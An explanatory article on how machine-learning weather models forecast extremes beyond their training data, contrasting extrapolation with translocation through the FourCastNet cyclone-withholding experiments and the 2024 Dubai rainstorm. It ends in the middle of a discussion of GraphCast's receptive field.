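# Extrapolation and translocation: how machine-learning models handle events beyond their training data

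## What is the difference between extrapolation and translocation?

Extrapolation and translocation are two ways a machine-learning model can correctly predict an event that has no precedent in the place where it happens. In extrapolation, the model extends what it learned from weaker events to one stronger than any in its training data. In translocation, it applies what it learned from comparable or stronger events of the same kind in other places. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) drew this distinction in *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation*, a study of AI weather models, which are neural networks that learn to forecast from past weather. They wanted to explain how some of these models had correctly forecast a rainstorm in Dubai in April 2024 that far exceeded anything in the local data.

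### How an AI weather model learns

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets these parameters. The training program feeds an example into the model, compares the output with the known right answer, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It goes through all the examples this way, usually many times. Developers set aside some data as test data for use after training, because a model can reproduce its training examples closely and still do badly on new ones.

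In an AI weather model, the example is the state of the atmosphere at one moment and the right answer is its state some hours later. For FourCastNet, a model from the chip company NVIDIA, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, write the step as

x(t + Δt) = M(x(t), θ)

where x(t) is the state of the global atmosphere at time t, M is the network, θ stands for its parameters and Δt is six hours. The state consists of 20 variables, such as wind and pressure, on a grid with a spacing of a quarter of a degree. To forecast further ahead, the program feeds each output back in as the next input, so that a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps. Other models vary the recipe (Google DeepMind's GraphCast takes in the two most recent states instead of one), but the principle is the same. Nobody writes the laws of motion into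 M. Whatever physics the network respects, it has picked up from the examples.

For over half a century, forecasting centres have instead relied on physics-based models, which solve the equations of atmospheric motion numerically and approximate processes, such as convection, that are too small for their grids. Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*, point out that these models have systematic biases and finite resolution but are not limited by the range of the historical data. The same equations apply even to a storm stronger than any on record. Learned models don't have this assurance, but they are fast and, on ordinary measures, accurate. GraphCast beat the high-resolution physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts on 90% of 1,380 targets, and AI weather models run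 some 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than the best numerical ones.

Most of the examples come from ERA5, the European centre's reconstruction of past global weather. A physics-based model produces ERA5, with fairly small adjustments to bring it closer to observations. FourCastNet's training data cover 1979 to 2015, and Sun and colleagues tested it on storms from 2018 to 2023. Because ERA5 is coarse, it underestimates some extremes, including rainfall and the most intense tropical cyclones. The strongest storm in the training data may therefore be much weaker than the actual storm was.

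### Out-of-distribution events and gray swans

An event is out-of-distribution only if it lies outside the range or the statistics of the training data. A day in 2019 is new to a model whose training data end in 2015, but in most respects it resembles thousands of earlier days. One formal version of this idea uses the convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains every training point. For pins on a board, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. By this definition, a new point is out-of-distribution if it falls outside the hull and in-distribution otherwise.

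This test is of little use for the atmosphere. Sun and colleagues note in the Dubai paper that such criteria are hard to evaluate in systems with many dimensions. Twenty variables at about a million grid points make 20 million numbers per state, while 37 years of six-hourly data contain only about 54,000 states. So few points cannot enclose any volume in a space of 20 million dimensions, so practically every new state falls outside their hull, even in ordinary weather. Researchers therefore pick a quantity and an area, such as the rain that falls in 12 hours within a box 100 km across, and compare the event with the training data for that quantity in that area. Whether an event counts as "out-of-distribution" depends on which quantity and area they pick.

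The extreme events at issue are called "grey swans". Lin and Emanuel (2015), in *Grey swan tropical cyclones*, used the term for high-impact storms that people would not predict from history alone but may foresee by combining physical knowledge with historical data. They contrasted these with "black swans", disasters that come as a surprise and leave people only the option of reacting quickly. One of their cases was the Persian Gulf, where no one has ever recorded a tropical cyclone. Lin and Emanuel simulated 3,100 storms that could threaten Dubai under the climate of 1980 to 2010. The worst reached winds of 115 metres per second and drove a surge of 7.4 metres into the city. Typhoon Haiyan, the most intense tropical cyclone they cite from observations worldwide, reached 87 metres per second.

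Research on AI models also uses the term "gray swan", but defines it by the training data instead of the historical record. It means a physically possible event so rare and strong that the training data contain no example of it. Cyclone Mahina, which struck northern Australia in 1899, is in the historical record but not in the training data of a model whose data begin in 1979.

Gray swans can be regional or global. A tropical cyclone of ordinary strength in the Gulf off Dubai would be a regional gray swan, because it would be unprecedented there but the training data includes many similar storms over other seas. The simulated storm with winds of 115 metres per second would be a global gray swan, because the training data contains nothing like it anywhere. In an article for SIAM News, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues apply the regional idea to extreme rain that is unheard of in one part of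 the world but common in others.

The distinction matters more for AI models than for climatology. Climate scientists usually call an event unprecedented when one variable, such as temperature, departs further from its local average than ever before. AI weather models often rescale each variable by its global mean and spread, so a value that breaks every record in a desert may still be within the range of the training data.

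### The two mechanisms

Sun and colleagues name two ways a model could correctly forecast the rain in a regional gray swan such as the Dubai storm. One is extrapolation, in which the model draws on weaker and more frequent storms of a similar kind near Dubai. The other is translocation, in which it draws on similar storms elsewhere that were comparably strong or stronger. For a global gray swan there are no such storms elsewhere, so the model could only extrapolate from weaker ones.

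Extrapolation and translocation both involve generalisation, but Sun and colleagues distinguish them because they pose different difficulties. In extrapolation the strength of the event is unfamiliar, while in translocation the place is. Transfer between places is not automatic. A weather model's inputs implicitly contain location, through latitude, longitude and terrain, so a network could in principle learn one set of rules for Arabia and another for Florida.

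Translocation also requires the events to be dynamically similar, meaning that the same physical process produces them and their variables are related in the same way. Similar strength on one measure, such as central pressure, is not enough. Tropical cyclones draw their energy from convection and the heat released by condensing vapour, whereas mid-latitude cyclones grow out of contrasts between warm and cold air. Both can have very low central pressure. In the tropics, winds strengthen markedly as pressure falls below about 1,000 hectopascals, but in the middle latitudes the link is much looser, and weak winds at low pressure are not uncommon. Sun and colleagues argue that a network responds to this whole pattern of relations and not to pressure alone. If so, training on deep winter lows over the North Atlantic would do little to prepare a network for hurricanes.

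Everyday usage, and sometimes the scientific literature, blurs the two terms. UChicago News' *AI is good at weather forecasting. Can it predict freak weather events?* uses "extrapolate" for a model that forecasts Atlantic hurricanes after learning from Pacific ones, which is translocation in the stricter terms. Messori and colleagues introduce record-breaking events as ones that require a model to extrapolate, but later note, in discussing the Dubai storm, that a local record can have precedents in a global model's training data.

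### An example with two regions

A toy case makes the difference exact. Let m be the inflow of moisture into a region and R the rain that results, in arbitrary units. Up to m = 10, rain simply equals inflow. Above 10 some further process sets in, and each additional unit of inflow adds 3 units of rain:

R = m, for m ≤ 10

R = 10 + 3(m − 10), for m > 10

The rule is the same everywhere. Region A is dry, and its data stop at an inflow of m = 10. Region B is wetter, and its data run up to m = 30, where the rain is 70. If an inflow of 25 reaches region A, the true rain is 10 + 3 × 15 = 55. A model that continues region A's trend predicts 25, while one that applies region B's relation predicts 55.

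| Inflow in region A | True rain | Region A's trend continued | Region B's relation applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 25 | 55 | 25 | 55 |
| 40 | 100 | 40 | No precedent; 100 if the slope of 3 continues |

The wrong forecast of 25 is two and a half times region A's record. A model can therefore forecast a value beyond anything in the local data and still fail to extrapolate accurately, which is what matters. More data from region A would not help if none of the values exceeded 10, because the bend does not show below that point.

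The usual scores would not reveal the problem either. If the model receives the name of the region along with m, it could learn the bent rule for both regions, or a straight line for A and the bent rule for B. Both solutions fit every training example perfectly and pass any test on days that resemble the training data. Their forecasts differ only when region A's inflow exceeds 10, which is when someone would most want the forecast.

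Neither region has data at m = 40. To predict 100, a model has to apply region B's relation to region A and extend it ten units past the end of region B's data. The forecast therefore involves both translocation and extrapolation, which Sun and colleagues explicitly say are not mutually exclusive. A model that is right at m = 25 could still be wrong at m = 40, for example if yet another process set in at m = 35.

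Even when a forecast matches the rain gauge, the match does not show how the model reached it. If region A's data ran to m = 15 instead of 10, they would include part of the steeper slope and end at a rain of 25. Continuing that slope to m = 25 would add 30 and give 55, the same answer that region B's relation gives.

Correctly forecasting a local record is weak evidence of extrapolation, because the model may have learned from comparable events in other regions. Two tests can help distinguish extrapolation from translocation. One is to retrain the model without region B's heavy rain and check whether it still predicts 55. Sun and colleagues did essentially this with real storms when they removed strong tropical cyclones from FourCastNet's training data. The other is to test the model on events more extreme than any in the training data for any region, since translocation could not explain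 success there.

The example also shows why "unprecedented" needs a stated variable as well as a stated place. An inflow of 25 is new in region A and unremarkable in region B. Suppose inflow is the product of wind w and humidity q, and that region A has had winds of 5 and humidities of 5, but never together. Its windiest days were dry (w = 5, q = 2) and its most humid days were calm (w = 2, q = 5). A day with w = q = 5 breaks no record for wind or humidity, yet its inflow of 25 is far outside the local range. Similarly, in the Dubai storm, low-level wind and humidity were each high but not unprecedented for the area, while the northward moisture transport they produced together was unprecedented there.

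A day can lie within the convex hull of the data and still have a record inflow. The point halfway between region A's windiest and most humid days, w = q = 3.5, is inside the hull, but its inflow of 12.25 is a record. Whether that day is out-of-distribution depends on whether one looks at wind and humidity or at their product.

### Why the two fail on different events

Extrapolation fails when a relation changes above the range of the data, as it does in region A at m = 10. Translocation avoids this problem if another region's data already include the change, but it fails when no region's data contain a comparable event. It can also apply a relation that doesn't hold locally. Suppose instead that dry air beneath the clouds in region A evaporates the extra rain, so that rain there continues to equal inflow above 10. The true value at m = 25 is then 25, as the local trend predicts, and region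 B's relation gives a false alarm of 55.

The checks needed before relying on a forecast therefore differ. For translocation, one can search the training data for events at least as strong and ask whether the same physical process produced them. For extrapolation, the training data contain no events that strong, so confidence has to come from a physical reason to think that the relation continues, or from a record of success on events deliberately kept out of training.

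The distinction matters in practice because a forecast may show no sign that it is wrong. A forecaster in region A who sees a prediction of 25 will find it plausible, even alarming, and prepare for less than half of the rain that is coming. Sun and colleagues regard such misses as the worst type of error when decisions depend on the forecast. A model that translocates well would avoid this miss in region A and could avoid similar ones in many places with short weather records. It could still miss a storm more extreme than any in its global training data.

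## What happens when a model has never seen a strong storm?

In May 2025, Sun and colleagues published the most direct test so far of whether an AI weather model can extrapolate. They removed strong tropical cyclones from the training data of FourCastNet, trained copies of the model on what remained, and had them forecast some of the strongest cyclones of recent years. Copies trained without any strong cyclones failed to forecast these storms. Copies trained without strong cyclones from just one ocean basin did considerably better there, which suggests translocation.

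### The five training sets

The researchers measured a cyclone's strength by the air pressure at its centre, which is lower in stronger storms. Each training example is a snapshot of the whole globe, so they could not remove a storm and keep the rest of the snapshot. Instead, they found the lowest sea-level pressure between 30°S and 30°N in every ERA5 snapshot from 1979 to 2015 and set a cutoff of 988 hectopascals (hPa). That is close to the typical ERA5 pressure of a Category 3 storm on the Saffir–Simpson scale, which ranks hurricanes by wind speed from 1 to 5.

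The noTC training set excludes every snapshot below the cutoff. It also excludes the two snapshots before each of these, because the last stage of training scores the model on two successive six-hour steps, and a strong storm would otherwise have appeared among the targets. Together, these exclusions removed 25% of the data.

| Training set | What the researchers removed | Strong tropical cyclones that remain |
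|---|---|---|
| Full | Nothing | All |
| Rand | A random 25% of snapshots, none with a strong tropical cyclone | All |
| noTC | Snapshots with pressure below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics | None |
| noWP | Snapshots with such pressure in the tropical Western Pacific | Those in other basins |
| noNA | Snapshots with such pressure in the tropical North Atlantic | Those in other basins |

Removing strong cyclones makes noTC a quarter smaller than Full and leaves less data for the months when those cyclones are most common. Either difference might worsen a model's forecasts. Rand controls for both because it has the same size and seasonal spread as noTC but keeps every strong cyclone. If models trained on Rand do as well as those trained on Full, neither size nor season can explain a failure of models trained on noTC.

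Training starts from random parameter values, and different starts give slightly different models. Sun and colleagues therefore trained five models on each set, 25 in all. Each model took about a week to train on four high-end graphics processors. They could not fine-tune the published FourCastNet instead, because it had already been trained on strong cyclones. They kept its design and settings but added random noise to the inputs during training, because forecasts were unstable without it.

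### The test storms

The test used 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 whose central pressure in ERA5 stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) call these Category 5, but the label is loose because ERA5 makes intense cyclones too weak, and more than 20 real storms reached Category 5 winds in those years. Their *Supporting Information* lists 13 storms in the Western Pacific (including typhoons Hagibis and Mangkhut), four in the North Atlantic and three in the Indian Ocean. One of the Indian Ocean storms never happened and appears in ERA5 only because of an error in the physics-based model behind it.

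The researchers ran two sets of forecasts for each storm. One set started a day before the storm's pressure reached 988 hPa, from a state that noTC's training data could have contained. The other started a day after, when the storm was already stronger than any tropical cyclone in those data. Because nobody knows the exact state of the atmosphere, they ran each model from 51 slightly different starting states. With five models per training set, that makes 255 forecasts per training set for each storm and starting time.

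### What the models forecast

From the earlier start, the Full and Rand models followed the fall in pressure fairly well, though both made the storms somewhat too weak. They performed alike, so losing a quarter of the data did no visible harm. The noTC models had some skill for about a day. Then, as the real storms approached 988 hPa, the forecast storms began deepening much more slowly, and the typical forecast barely got below 980 hPa.

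When the forecasts started later, the noTC models were given a storm that was already strong and still growing, yet they predicted that it would weaken, apparently towards the pressures in their training data. None of their forecasts got as low as the lowest pressures in ERA5, and Sun told UChicago News that the model "always underestimated the event". A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the simulation had become unstable and was about to break down.

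Hurricane Lee, which crossed the Atlantic in September 2023, shows the difference. Its winds rose by 140 kilometres per hour within 24 hours, and its pressure in ERA5 fell to about 960 hPa. The Full and Rand models forecast this rapid intensification about a day late, and almost all of their 255 forecasts went below 970 hPa. In all the noTC forecasts, Lee weakened at first, then slowly regained strength but stayed above 980 hPa for the whole five days. The paper classes the forecast storm as a moderate Category 3, while the SIAM News article by Sun and colleagues puts it in the Category 2 range. In either case, the noTC forecasts missed a potential major disaster, and nothing in them indicated the error.

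The three versions, Full, Rand and noTC, scored about the same on ordinary weather. Sun and colleagues started forecasts on the 1st and 15th of each month of 2018 and scored them on the large-scale pressure pattern and on winds about 1.5 kilometres up, both for the globe and for the tropics alone. The versions also did equally well on Category 1 and 2 cyclones, and even on the tracks of the 20 strong ones. A cyclone's track depends mostly on the large-scale winds that carry it, and these are not rare. A developer who checked only these scores would have had no reason to prefer Full to noTC.

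### Strong storms from other oceans

The models trained without strong storms in one basin, noWP and noNA, did much better in that basin than noTC. Both forecast that every test storm there would intensify, from both the early and late starts, and many of their forecasts reached pressures well below 970 hPa. On 3 of the 13 Western Pacific storms, noWP performed about as well as Full.

This is good evidence of translocation. In noWP's training data, no Western Pacific cyclone has a pressure below 988 hPa. A network could have fitted the data by learning a separate rule for this region, that storms there never get stronger than that. The forecasts show that the model did not learn such a rule, or at least not a strict one.

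The transfer was incomplete, however, and the experiment doesn't establish why. Sun and colleagues suggest that the one-basin models had fewer strong storms to learn from. This is plausible for noWP, which lost about 51% of the strong-storm samples removed in noTC. It is less convincing for noNA, which lost only about 9% of them but still did worse than Full. With only four Atlantic test storms, the shortfall may be partly due to chance. Some of what the network learns about strong cyclones may also be specific to a region.

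A further control could have separated the two explanations by removing as many strong-storm snapshots as noWP lost, but from all basins in proportion. If models trained on that set did as badly in the Western Pacific as noWP, the shortage of examples would explain the poor performance. If they did better, the location of the removed snapshots would matter.

### Why deep lows outside the tropics did not help

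The training data for the noTC models did include pressures below 988 hPa. The researchers applied the cut only to the tropics, so the data still contained many midlatitude storms with central pressures as low as those of the test cyclones. Unfamiliar pressure values therefore cannot explain the failure.

What the model learned about storms transferred between the Western Pacific and the North Atlantic, but not from the midlatitudes to the tropics. Sun and colleagues attribute this failure to the different physics of tropical and midlatitude storms, which shows in the looser link between pressure and wind in the midlatitudes. Their plots of how often each combination of pressure and surface wind occurs look much alike for the two basins, but the plot for latitudes 40° to 60°N looks different.

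This explanation fits the results, but the experiment does not rule out others. Typhoons and Atlantic hurricanes share a relation between pressure and wind, but they also form at similar latitudes, over warm water and in moist air. Midlatitude lows differ from them in all of these respects. The network may have relied on any of these features, so it is still unclear how similar two kinds of event must be, and in which respects, before a model can apply what it learned from one to the other.

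### The balance between wind and pressure

Sun and colleagues also examined whether the forecast storms were physically consistent. Above the lowest layer of the atmosphere, where friction matters, the air circling a tropical cyclone is close to what meteorologists call gradient-wind balance. The pressure force pulling the air inwards equals the sum of the centrifugal force and the Coriolis force, which comes from the Earth's rotation:

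g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

Here Z is the height of a constant-pressure surface, r is the distance from the storm's centre, g is the acceleration due to gravity, V is the speed of the wind around the centre, and f measures the strength of the Coriolis effect at the storm's latitude.

For a wind of 50 metres per second, 50 kilometres from the centre of a storm at 20° latitude, where f is about 0.00005 per second, the centrifugal term is 50²/50,000 = 0.05 and the Coriolis term is 0.0025, both in metres per second squared. Dividing their sum by g gives a slope of about 0.0054, so the pressure surface has to rise about 5.4 metres per kilometre outwards. If a forecast combines this wind with a much gentler slope, its wind and pressure are inconsistent with each other.

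For the test, the researchers calculated V from the forecast heights of the 500 hPa surface, between five and six kilometres up, and compared it with the wind the model had forecast there. The two agreed at all distances from the storm's centre in ERA5, but disagreed within about 200 kilometres of it in the forecasts. There, V peaked at about the same speed as the forecast wind, but too far from the centre. The mismatch was largest in forecasts that started from strong storms, and it affected the Full models as well as noTC. In forecasts from the early start, Full came slightly closer to balance than noTC, though the difference was within the uncertainty.

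The Full models forecast strong cyclones fairly well without this balance, so its absence cannot be the main reason noTC failed. Sun and colleagues attribute the failure to the examples missing from its training data. The Full models produced roughly the right central pressure without getting the inner storm's structure right, so their good forecasts are not evidence that they had learned the governing physics.

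Tests of newer models have given mixed results. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) reports the rank correlation between each forecast storm's strongest wind and its lowest pressure. It was −0.83 for Google DeepMind's FGN and −0.84 for its GenCast, close to the −0.88 in the European centre's operational analyses. This correlation shows whether deeper storms have stronger winds, which is a looser test than gradient-wind balance because a model can pass it while placing those winds at the wrong distance from the centre. Rice University's *AI weather models show promise for hurricane forecasts* describes a comparison of Pangu-Weather and Aurora with ERA5 on roughly 200 storms, which again found physical limitations.

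### How far the result reaches

Sun and colleagues chose FourCastNet because it was the first leading AI weather model that others could train themselves and because it costs much less to train than its successors. They expect newer models to fail to extrapolate too, because those models learn in essentially the same way. They also cite work that found FourCastNet's cyclone forecasts comparable to those of newer models. These are reasons to suspect a general problem, but the experiment covers only one architecture and one kind of event. The researchers acknowledge that models may be able to learn other extremes from weaker examples.

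There was also a wide gap between the training data, which stopped at 988 hPa, and the test storms, which all went below 970 hPa. A real gray swan might exceed the strongest storm on record by much less. The noTC models might have done tolerably well on a storm that peaked at 982 hPa, for example, since their forecasts did get a few hectopascals past the limit of their tropical data, but no test storm was that weak. Still, every test storm passed through the range between 988 and 970 hPa as it strengthened, and the forecasts fell behind as soon as it entered that range. A narrower gap would probably have meant smaller errors, but that would not have shown that the model could extrapolate.

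The cut also distorted the data just above 988 hPa. Dropping the 12 hours before each crossing of that threshold removed many storms when they were deepening fastest. Suppose ten storms are at 990 hPa and six of them will fall below 988 within 12 hours. The noTC data keep only the other four, which are about to level off or weaken. A model that fits those four well will forecast that storms stop deepening at 990 hPa.

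Every record has a strongest storm, but in a natural record few storms come near that limit, whereas the cut at 988 hPa ran through a range that held a quarter of the data. Some of the stall in the noTC forecasts may therefore come from a rule that the network learned correctly from lopsided examples, namely that storms do not deepen past the cut. Any experiment that removes cases according to how they turned out has this problem to some degree. The noWP experiment applied the same cut to Western Pacific storms, and its result suggests that examples from other regions can largely overcome the problem.

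### Generating a storm instead of forecasting one

*Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (Tsao, Chaney and colleagues, October 2026) seems at first to contradict Sun and colleagues. It presents StormGen, a diffusion model trained on hourly rainfall over southeast Texas from 2015 to 2024. Diffusion models are networks that turn random noise step by step into a realistic example, as AI image generators do. A user gives StormGen the first hours of rain from a real storm and a description of the storm wanted, such as its duration and peak rainfall rate. StormGen then generates hourly rain maps for the rest of the storm, producing a different sequence with each new draw of noise.

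To test the model on unseen extremes, Tsao and colleagues removed the 96 storm windows with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak intensity from the training data, including Hurricane Harvey, which flooded Houston in 2017. For each of the 96, they generated 32 storms from the initial rain plus a request for an extreme storm. They defined "extreme" from the remaining training data and gave the model no information about how long or intense the real storm had been.

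The generated storms filled the region beyond the boundary. For a typical withheld storm, about 11 of the 32 generated storms (34.4%) came within a factor of 1.25 of the real one in both duration and peak intensity. This share did not fall systematically as the withheld storms became more severe. Tsao and colleagues conclude that the model had learned relationships that allow some extrapolation.

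Harvey was the hardest case. From a single hour of rain near the time of landfall, StormGen produced 64 continuations lasting 32 to 96 hours. Over two watersheds north of downtown Houston, their median rainfall for the next 24 hours was 268 millimetres, compared with 168 in the reference data, and one in ten continuations exceeded about 460 millimetres. The median was about 60% too high, the opposite of the noTC models' error. StormGen generally tends to produce long, wet storms.

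A noTC model had to forecast from the state of the atmosphere around Hurricane Lee whether the storm would become exceptional, whereas the request to StormGen already specified this. Suppose that 2 out of 100 rainy mornings in Texas lead to an extreme storm. A user who requests an extreme storm for all 100 mornings will get good likenesses of the two real storms and 98 storms that never happen. An engineer who wants to know what a drainage system might have to withstand can use all 100, but they would be worthless as a forecast because they do not distinguish the two dangerous mornings from the rest. Tsao and colleagues want the generated storms treated as scenarios, and say that their frequency and magnitude need calibration before anyone uses them to estimate probabilities.

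StormGen shows that a neural network's output can leave the range of its training data when the request calls for it, so the ceiling in the noTC forecasts is not a general limit of neural networks. But the model may have generated the withheld storms more by combining familiar properties than by exceeding them, because the boundary of the training data depends on duration and intensity together. The training data could include storms as long as some of the withheld ones and others as intense, but none that were both.

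The paper also appears unfinished. For a later experiment on flood response, the introduction reports that coverage rose from 60% to 76%, while the main text reports a rise from 72.4% to 96.6%. The main text also notes that this experiment used perturbed historical storms instead of StormGen's output. The paper reports no such substitution for the withheld-storm test, but that test's results still deserve some caution until others reproduce them.

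In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) also choose the outcome first. They started from Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, and repeatedly made small changes to the initial conditions until the storm in a weather model's forecast turned towards the US East Coast, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012. The storm's minimum pressure was more than 20 hPa below Sandy's. The model does not resolve a hurricane's core, and they say they don't know how much that matters. Their method finds a starting state that leads to a disaster, but it does not test whether the model can distinguish such a state from thousands of harmless ones.

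### Repetitions and newer models

In their November 2026 review, Messori and colleagues compare the FourCastNet experiment with only one other test that withheld training data. In 2019, Scher and Messori trained a network on the Lorenz-63 system, a highly simplified model of convection whose three equations behave chaotically. The network reproduced the system's behaviour almost perfectly when its training data covered all the states that the system visits. When they withheld any part of those states, it did very poorly in that part. The result agrees with that of Sun and colleagues, but it concerns gaps anywhere in the data rather than specifically events stronger than the rest.

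Newer models have been tested on many strong cyclones, but mostly after training on data that included strong cyclones. Chalumeau and colleagues ran GenCast, FGN and FourCastNet 3 (a successor of the model that Sun and colleagues used) on 178 cyclones from 2021 to 2023 and from 2025. All three models produce ensembles instead of single forecasts. FGN located the storms better than the European centre's physics-based ensemble in about 90% of the 41 cases scored for 2025, but its peak winds were still too weak, as were GenCast's. Nobody had removed strong storms from the training data, so these results show how the models handle rare storms with precedents and are little evidence of how they would handle unprecedented ones.

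The main evidence that newer architectures can go beyond their data concerns heat waves and comes partly from the same Chicago group. In *Beyond the Unseen*, Wikner, Arcomano and colleagues (2025) simulated 100,000 years of an unchanging climate with a coarse physics-based model. They trained AI climate emulators, networks that generate long stretches of artificial weather, on just 100 of those years. The rest of the simulation serves as the ground truth for events too rare for the training data.

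*Can AI Climate Emulators Quantify the Statistics of the Rarest Unseen Weather* (Wikner, Lancelin and colleagues, April 2026) reports results for two architectures, SFNO and Pangu. Both produced heat waves far rarer than any that 100 years would normally contain, and the surrounding weather patterns resembled those in the long simulation. However, the emulators misjudged how often such events occur. Pangu consistently made extremes too weak, which the researchers trace to spectral bias, the tendency of networks to learn large-scale features better than small ones. Both emulators also lacked a soil moisture variable. After a simple correction of the mean and spread, they estimated the rarest heat waves more accurately than standard extreme-value statistics did.

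This experiment differs from the cyclone experiment in its event, architecture and task. The emulators had to get heat-wave statistics right over thousands of years, not forecast a particular heat wave. No events were deliberately removed from the training data, so it did not systematically lack the moments when a heat wave was building up. The result does not by itself establish extrapolation in the strict sense, because the emulators learned from the whole globe, and a heat wave unprecedented over France may have had precedents elsewhere in the 100 years of training data.

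The same doubt applies to *Quantifying Very Extreme Precipitation and Temperature Using Huge Ensembles* (2025), a study of rain and heat in the United States that analyses 10,560 years of weather from an emulator trained on ERA5. The published version, *Quantifying very extreme precipitation and temperature*, reports that the emulator produced extremes outside the range of its training data. But ERA5 is too short to show whether these extremes are correct, and the study presents its estimates as reliable only on the assumption that the emulator mimics real weather well.

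The closest repetition of the noTC design is under way in Belgium. In *Can AI Weather Models Extrapolate Extremes?*, Dewettinck, Van den Bleeken and colleagues (2026) train a graph neural network, the type of network behind GraphCast, on a detailed simulation of Western Europe's climate, and a second one on the same data with the heaviest rainfall masked. By comparing both with the original simulation, they can measure how much of the missing rain the second network restores, over periods from an hour to several days. Their conference abstract of June 2026 describes the method but gives no results.

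## How did AI models forecast Dubai's 2024 rain without a local precedent?

In April 2024, a storm brought Dubai nearly twice as much rain as any storm in the local data used to train AI weather models. Two of these models, Google DeepMind's GraphCast and the European centre's AIFS, forecast it accurately up to eight days ahead. Sun and colleagues attribute this to translocation, meaning the models had learned from similar storms in other regions. Their evidence makes this likely, but it is mostly indirect and does not rule out that extrapolation also helped.

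### The storm and the forecasts

The storm began as a trough, an elongated zone of low pressure, which moved southeast from Türkiye and became a separate low over the Persian Gulf. Beneath it, moist air flowed in from the Indian Ocean. Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier report in *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates* that Dubai Airport received 144 millimetres of rain in 24 hours, about a year and a half's worth. The wettest station in the country collected 259.5 millimetres, reportedly a national record. Sun and colleagues cite five deaths and insured losses of about US$3 billion.

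ERA5 is too coarse to show such local peaks. Its 12-hour rainfall, averaged over a box 100 kilometres across and centred on the city, reached 60 millimetres. The highest value for the same box between 1979 and 2021 was 33 millimetres. That period covers the training data of both GraphCast and FuXi, a Chinese model that Sun and colleagues also tested. They compared the forecasts with ERA5 rather than rain gauges because the models had learned rainfall only from ERA5.

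| 12-hour rain around Dubai | Peak (mm) |
|---|---|
| ERA5, April 2024 | 60 |
| Highest in ERA5, 1979–2021 | 33 |
| GraphCast, 5 days ahead | 55 |
| GraphCast, 8 days ahead | about 41 |
| FuXi, 1 day ahead | 44 |
| FuXi, 5 days ahead | about 25 |

Five days ahead, GraphCast and FuXi both predicted the rain's location correctly and its timing to within one or two six-hour steps. GraphCast's total for 15 to 18 April was about 15% too low. FuXi's peak was less than half the true value and below the old local maximum, so it did not predict a record.

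These figures come from the first version of the study, which used a GraphCast configuration with 13 vertical levels. For the second version, Sun and colleagues switched to 37 levels and added AIFS. GraphCast's eight-day forecast again exceeded the old maximum near Dubai. In the final version, *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Science Advances, October 2026), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues judge both GraphCast and AIFS accurate up to eight days ahead. They are also more cautious about the cause, writing that the analyses "suggest" GraphCast's success stems from translocation, which they had stated as fact in the first version.

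The European centre's physics-based model also forecast the storm well, and somewhat earlier. Magnusson and colleagues compared its ensemble with re-forecasts, which are forecasts run for past dates to show what is normal for the model. Ten days before the storm, the ensemble's average for Dubai had reached the highest value in the re-forecasts. From about a week ahead, the average stayed at 70 to 80 millimetres in 24 hours, around four times that value. AIFS began to forecast heavy rain one or two days after the physics-based model did, and its map of the rain was smoother. The amount at any one spot remained very uncertain. Even in the last day before the storm, members of the physics-based ensemble ranged from 20 to almost 200 millimetres for Dubai.

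Magnusson and colleagues attribute the long warning to the storm's large-scale causes, which were unusually predictable. This also made the AI models' task easier. Air pressure at sea level and the height of the 500 hPa surface both stayed well within the range of the local training data, so a model could forecast the low's movement from familiar weather. A model needed translocation or extrapolation only for the northward flow of moisture and the resulting rain, which had no precedent around Dubai.

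### The search for similar storms

If the models translocated, their training data must have contained suitable storms from other places. Sun and colleagues looked for such storms in ERA5 between 20° and 50°N. A tracking program marked every local minimum in sea-level pressure at three-hour intervals and followed it from one map to the next. The researchers discarded lows within 500 kilometres of a known tropical cyclone, because tropical cyclones produce heavy rain by a different process. They kept the remaining lows that occurred between November and April and brought more than 60 millimetres of rain in 12 hours somewhere within 1,500 kilometres of their centre.

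They found many such storms, the wettest of which brought 126 millimetres. When they averaged the storms' maps and centred the result on Dubai, the pattern of pressure and rain closely resembled that of April 2024, though averaging had weakened it. The combination of strong northward wind and high humidity that was new to Dubai also occurred among these storms. The Dubai storm was therefore a regional gray swan but not a global one.

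The search shows that the models had the opportunity to translocate, but not whether they did. Its criteria are also fairly loose, covering only the type of storm, the season and the amount of rain. They do not include thunderstorm-like convection, which Magnusson and colleagues think probably caused the large local differences in rainfall around Dubai. Deep midlatitude lows did not help FourCastNet with tropical cyclones, so the type of storm clearly matters, but the search relies on the assumption that little else has to match.

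ERA5 probably makes translocation easier. Its rain comes largely from a physics-based model that uses the same equations and approximations of convection over Dubai as over Florida. A network that has learned how this model makes rain in Florida has therefore learned most of what it needs to forecast ERA5's rain in Dubai. Real rain also depends on local details that the approximations miss. The European centre's reconstruction, assembled from six-hour forecasts, gave Dubai 48 millimetres for the day on which the airport gauge collected 144. Accurate forecasts of ERA5's rain are therefore weaker evidence about the rain that fell on the city.

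### What the receptive field reveals

Sun and colleagues wrote in the first version of their paper that an unambiguous demonstration would require training GraphCast from scratch without the strong storms in other regions. They had run this kind of test with FourCastNet, which could forecast strong cyclones in one ocean basin after learning from those in others. GraphCast takes far more computation to train, so they instead computed the trained network's effective receptive field, the part of the input that measurably influences a chosen output.

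They started GraphCast from the state of the atmosphere at 12:00 UTC on 15 April 2024 and ran it for a single six-hour step. Near Dubai, they picked the grid cell with the most forecast rain, P. For each number Xᵢ in the input, such as the humidity at one height over one place, they then calculated

∂P/∂Xᵢ

which is the change in P per unit of a very small change in Xᵢ. The calculation, called backpropagation, works backwards through the network's layers. Training uses the same procedure to find out how each parameter affects the error. Here it starts from the rain in one cell and ends at the inputs. On a map of the results, large values mark the places whose weather most affects the forecast for Dubai.

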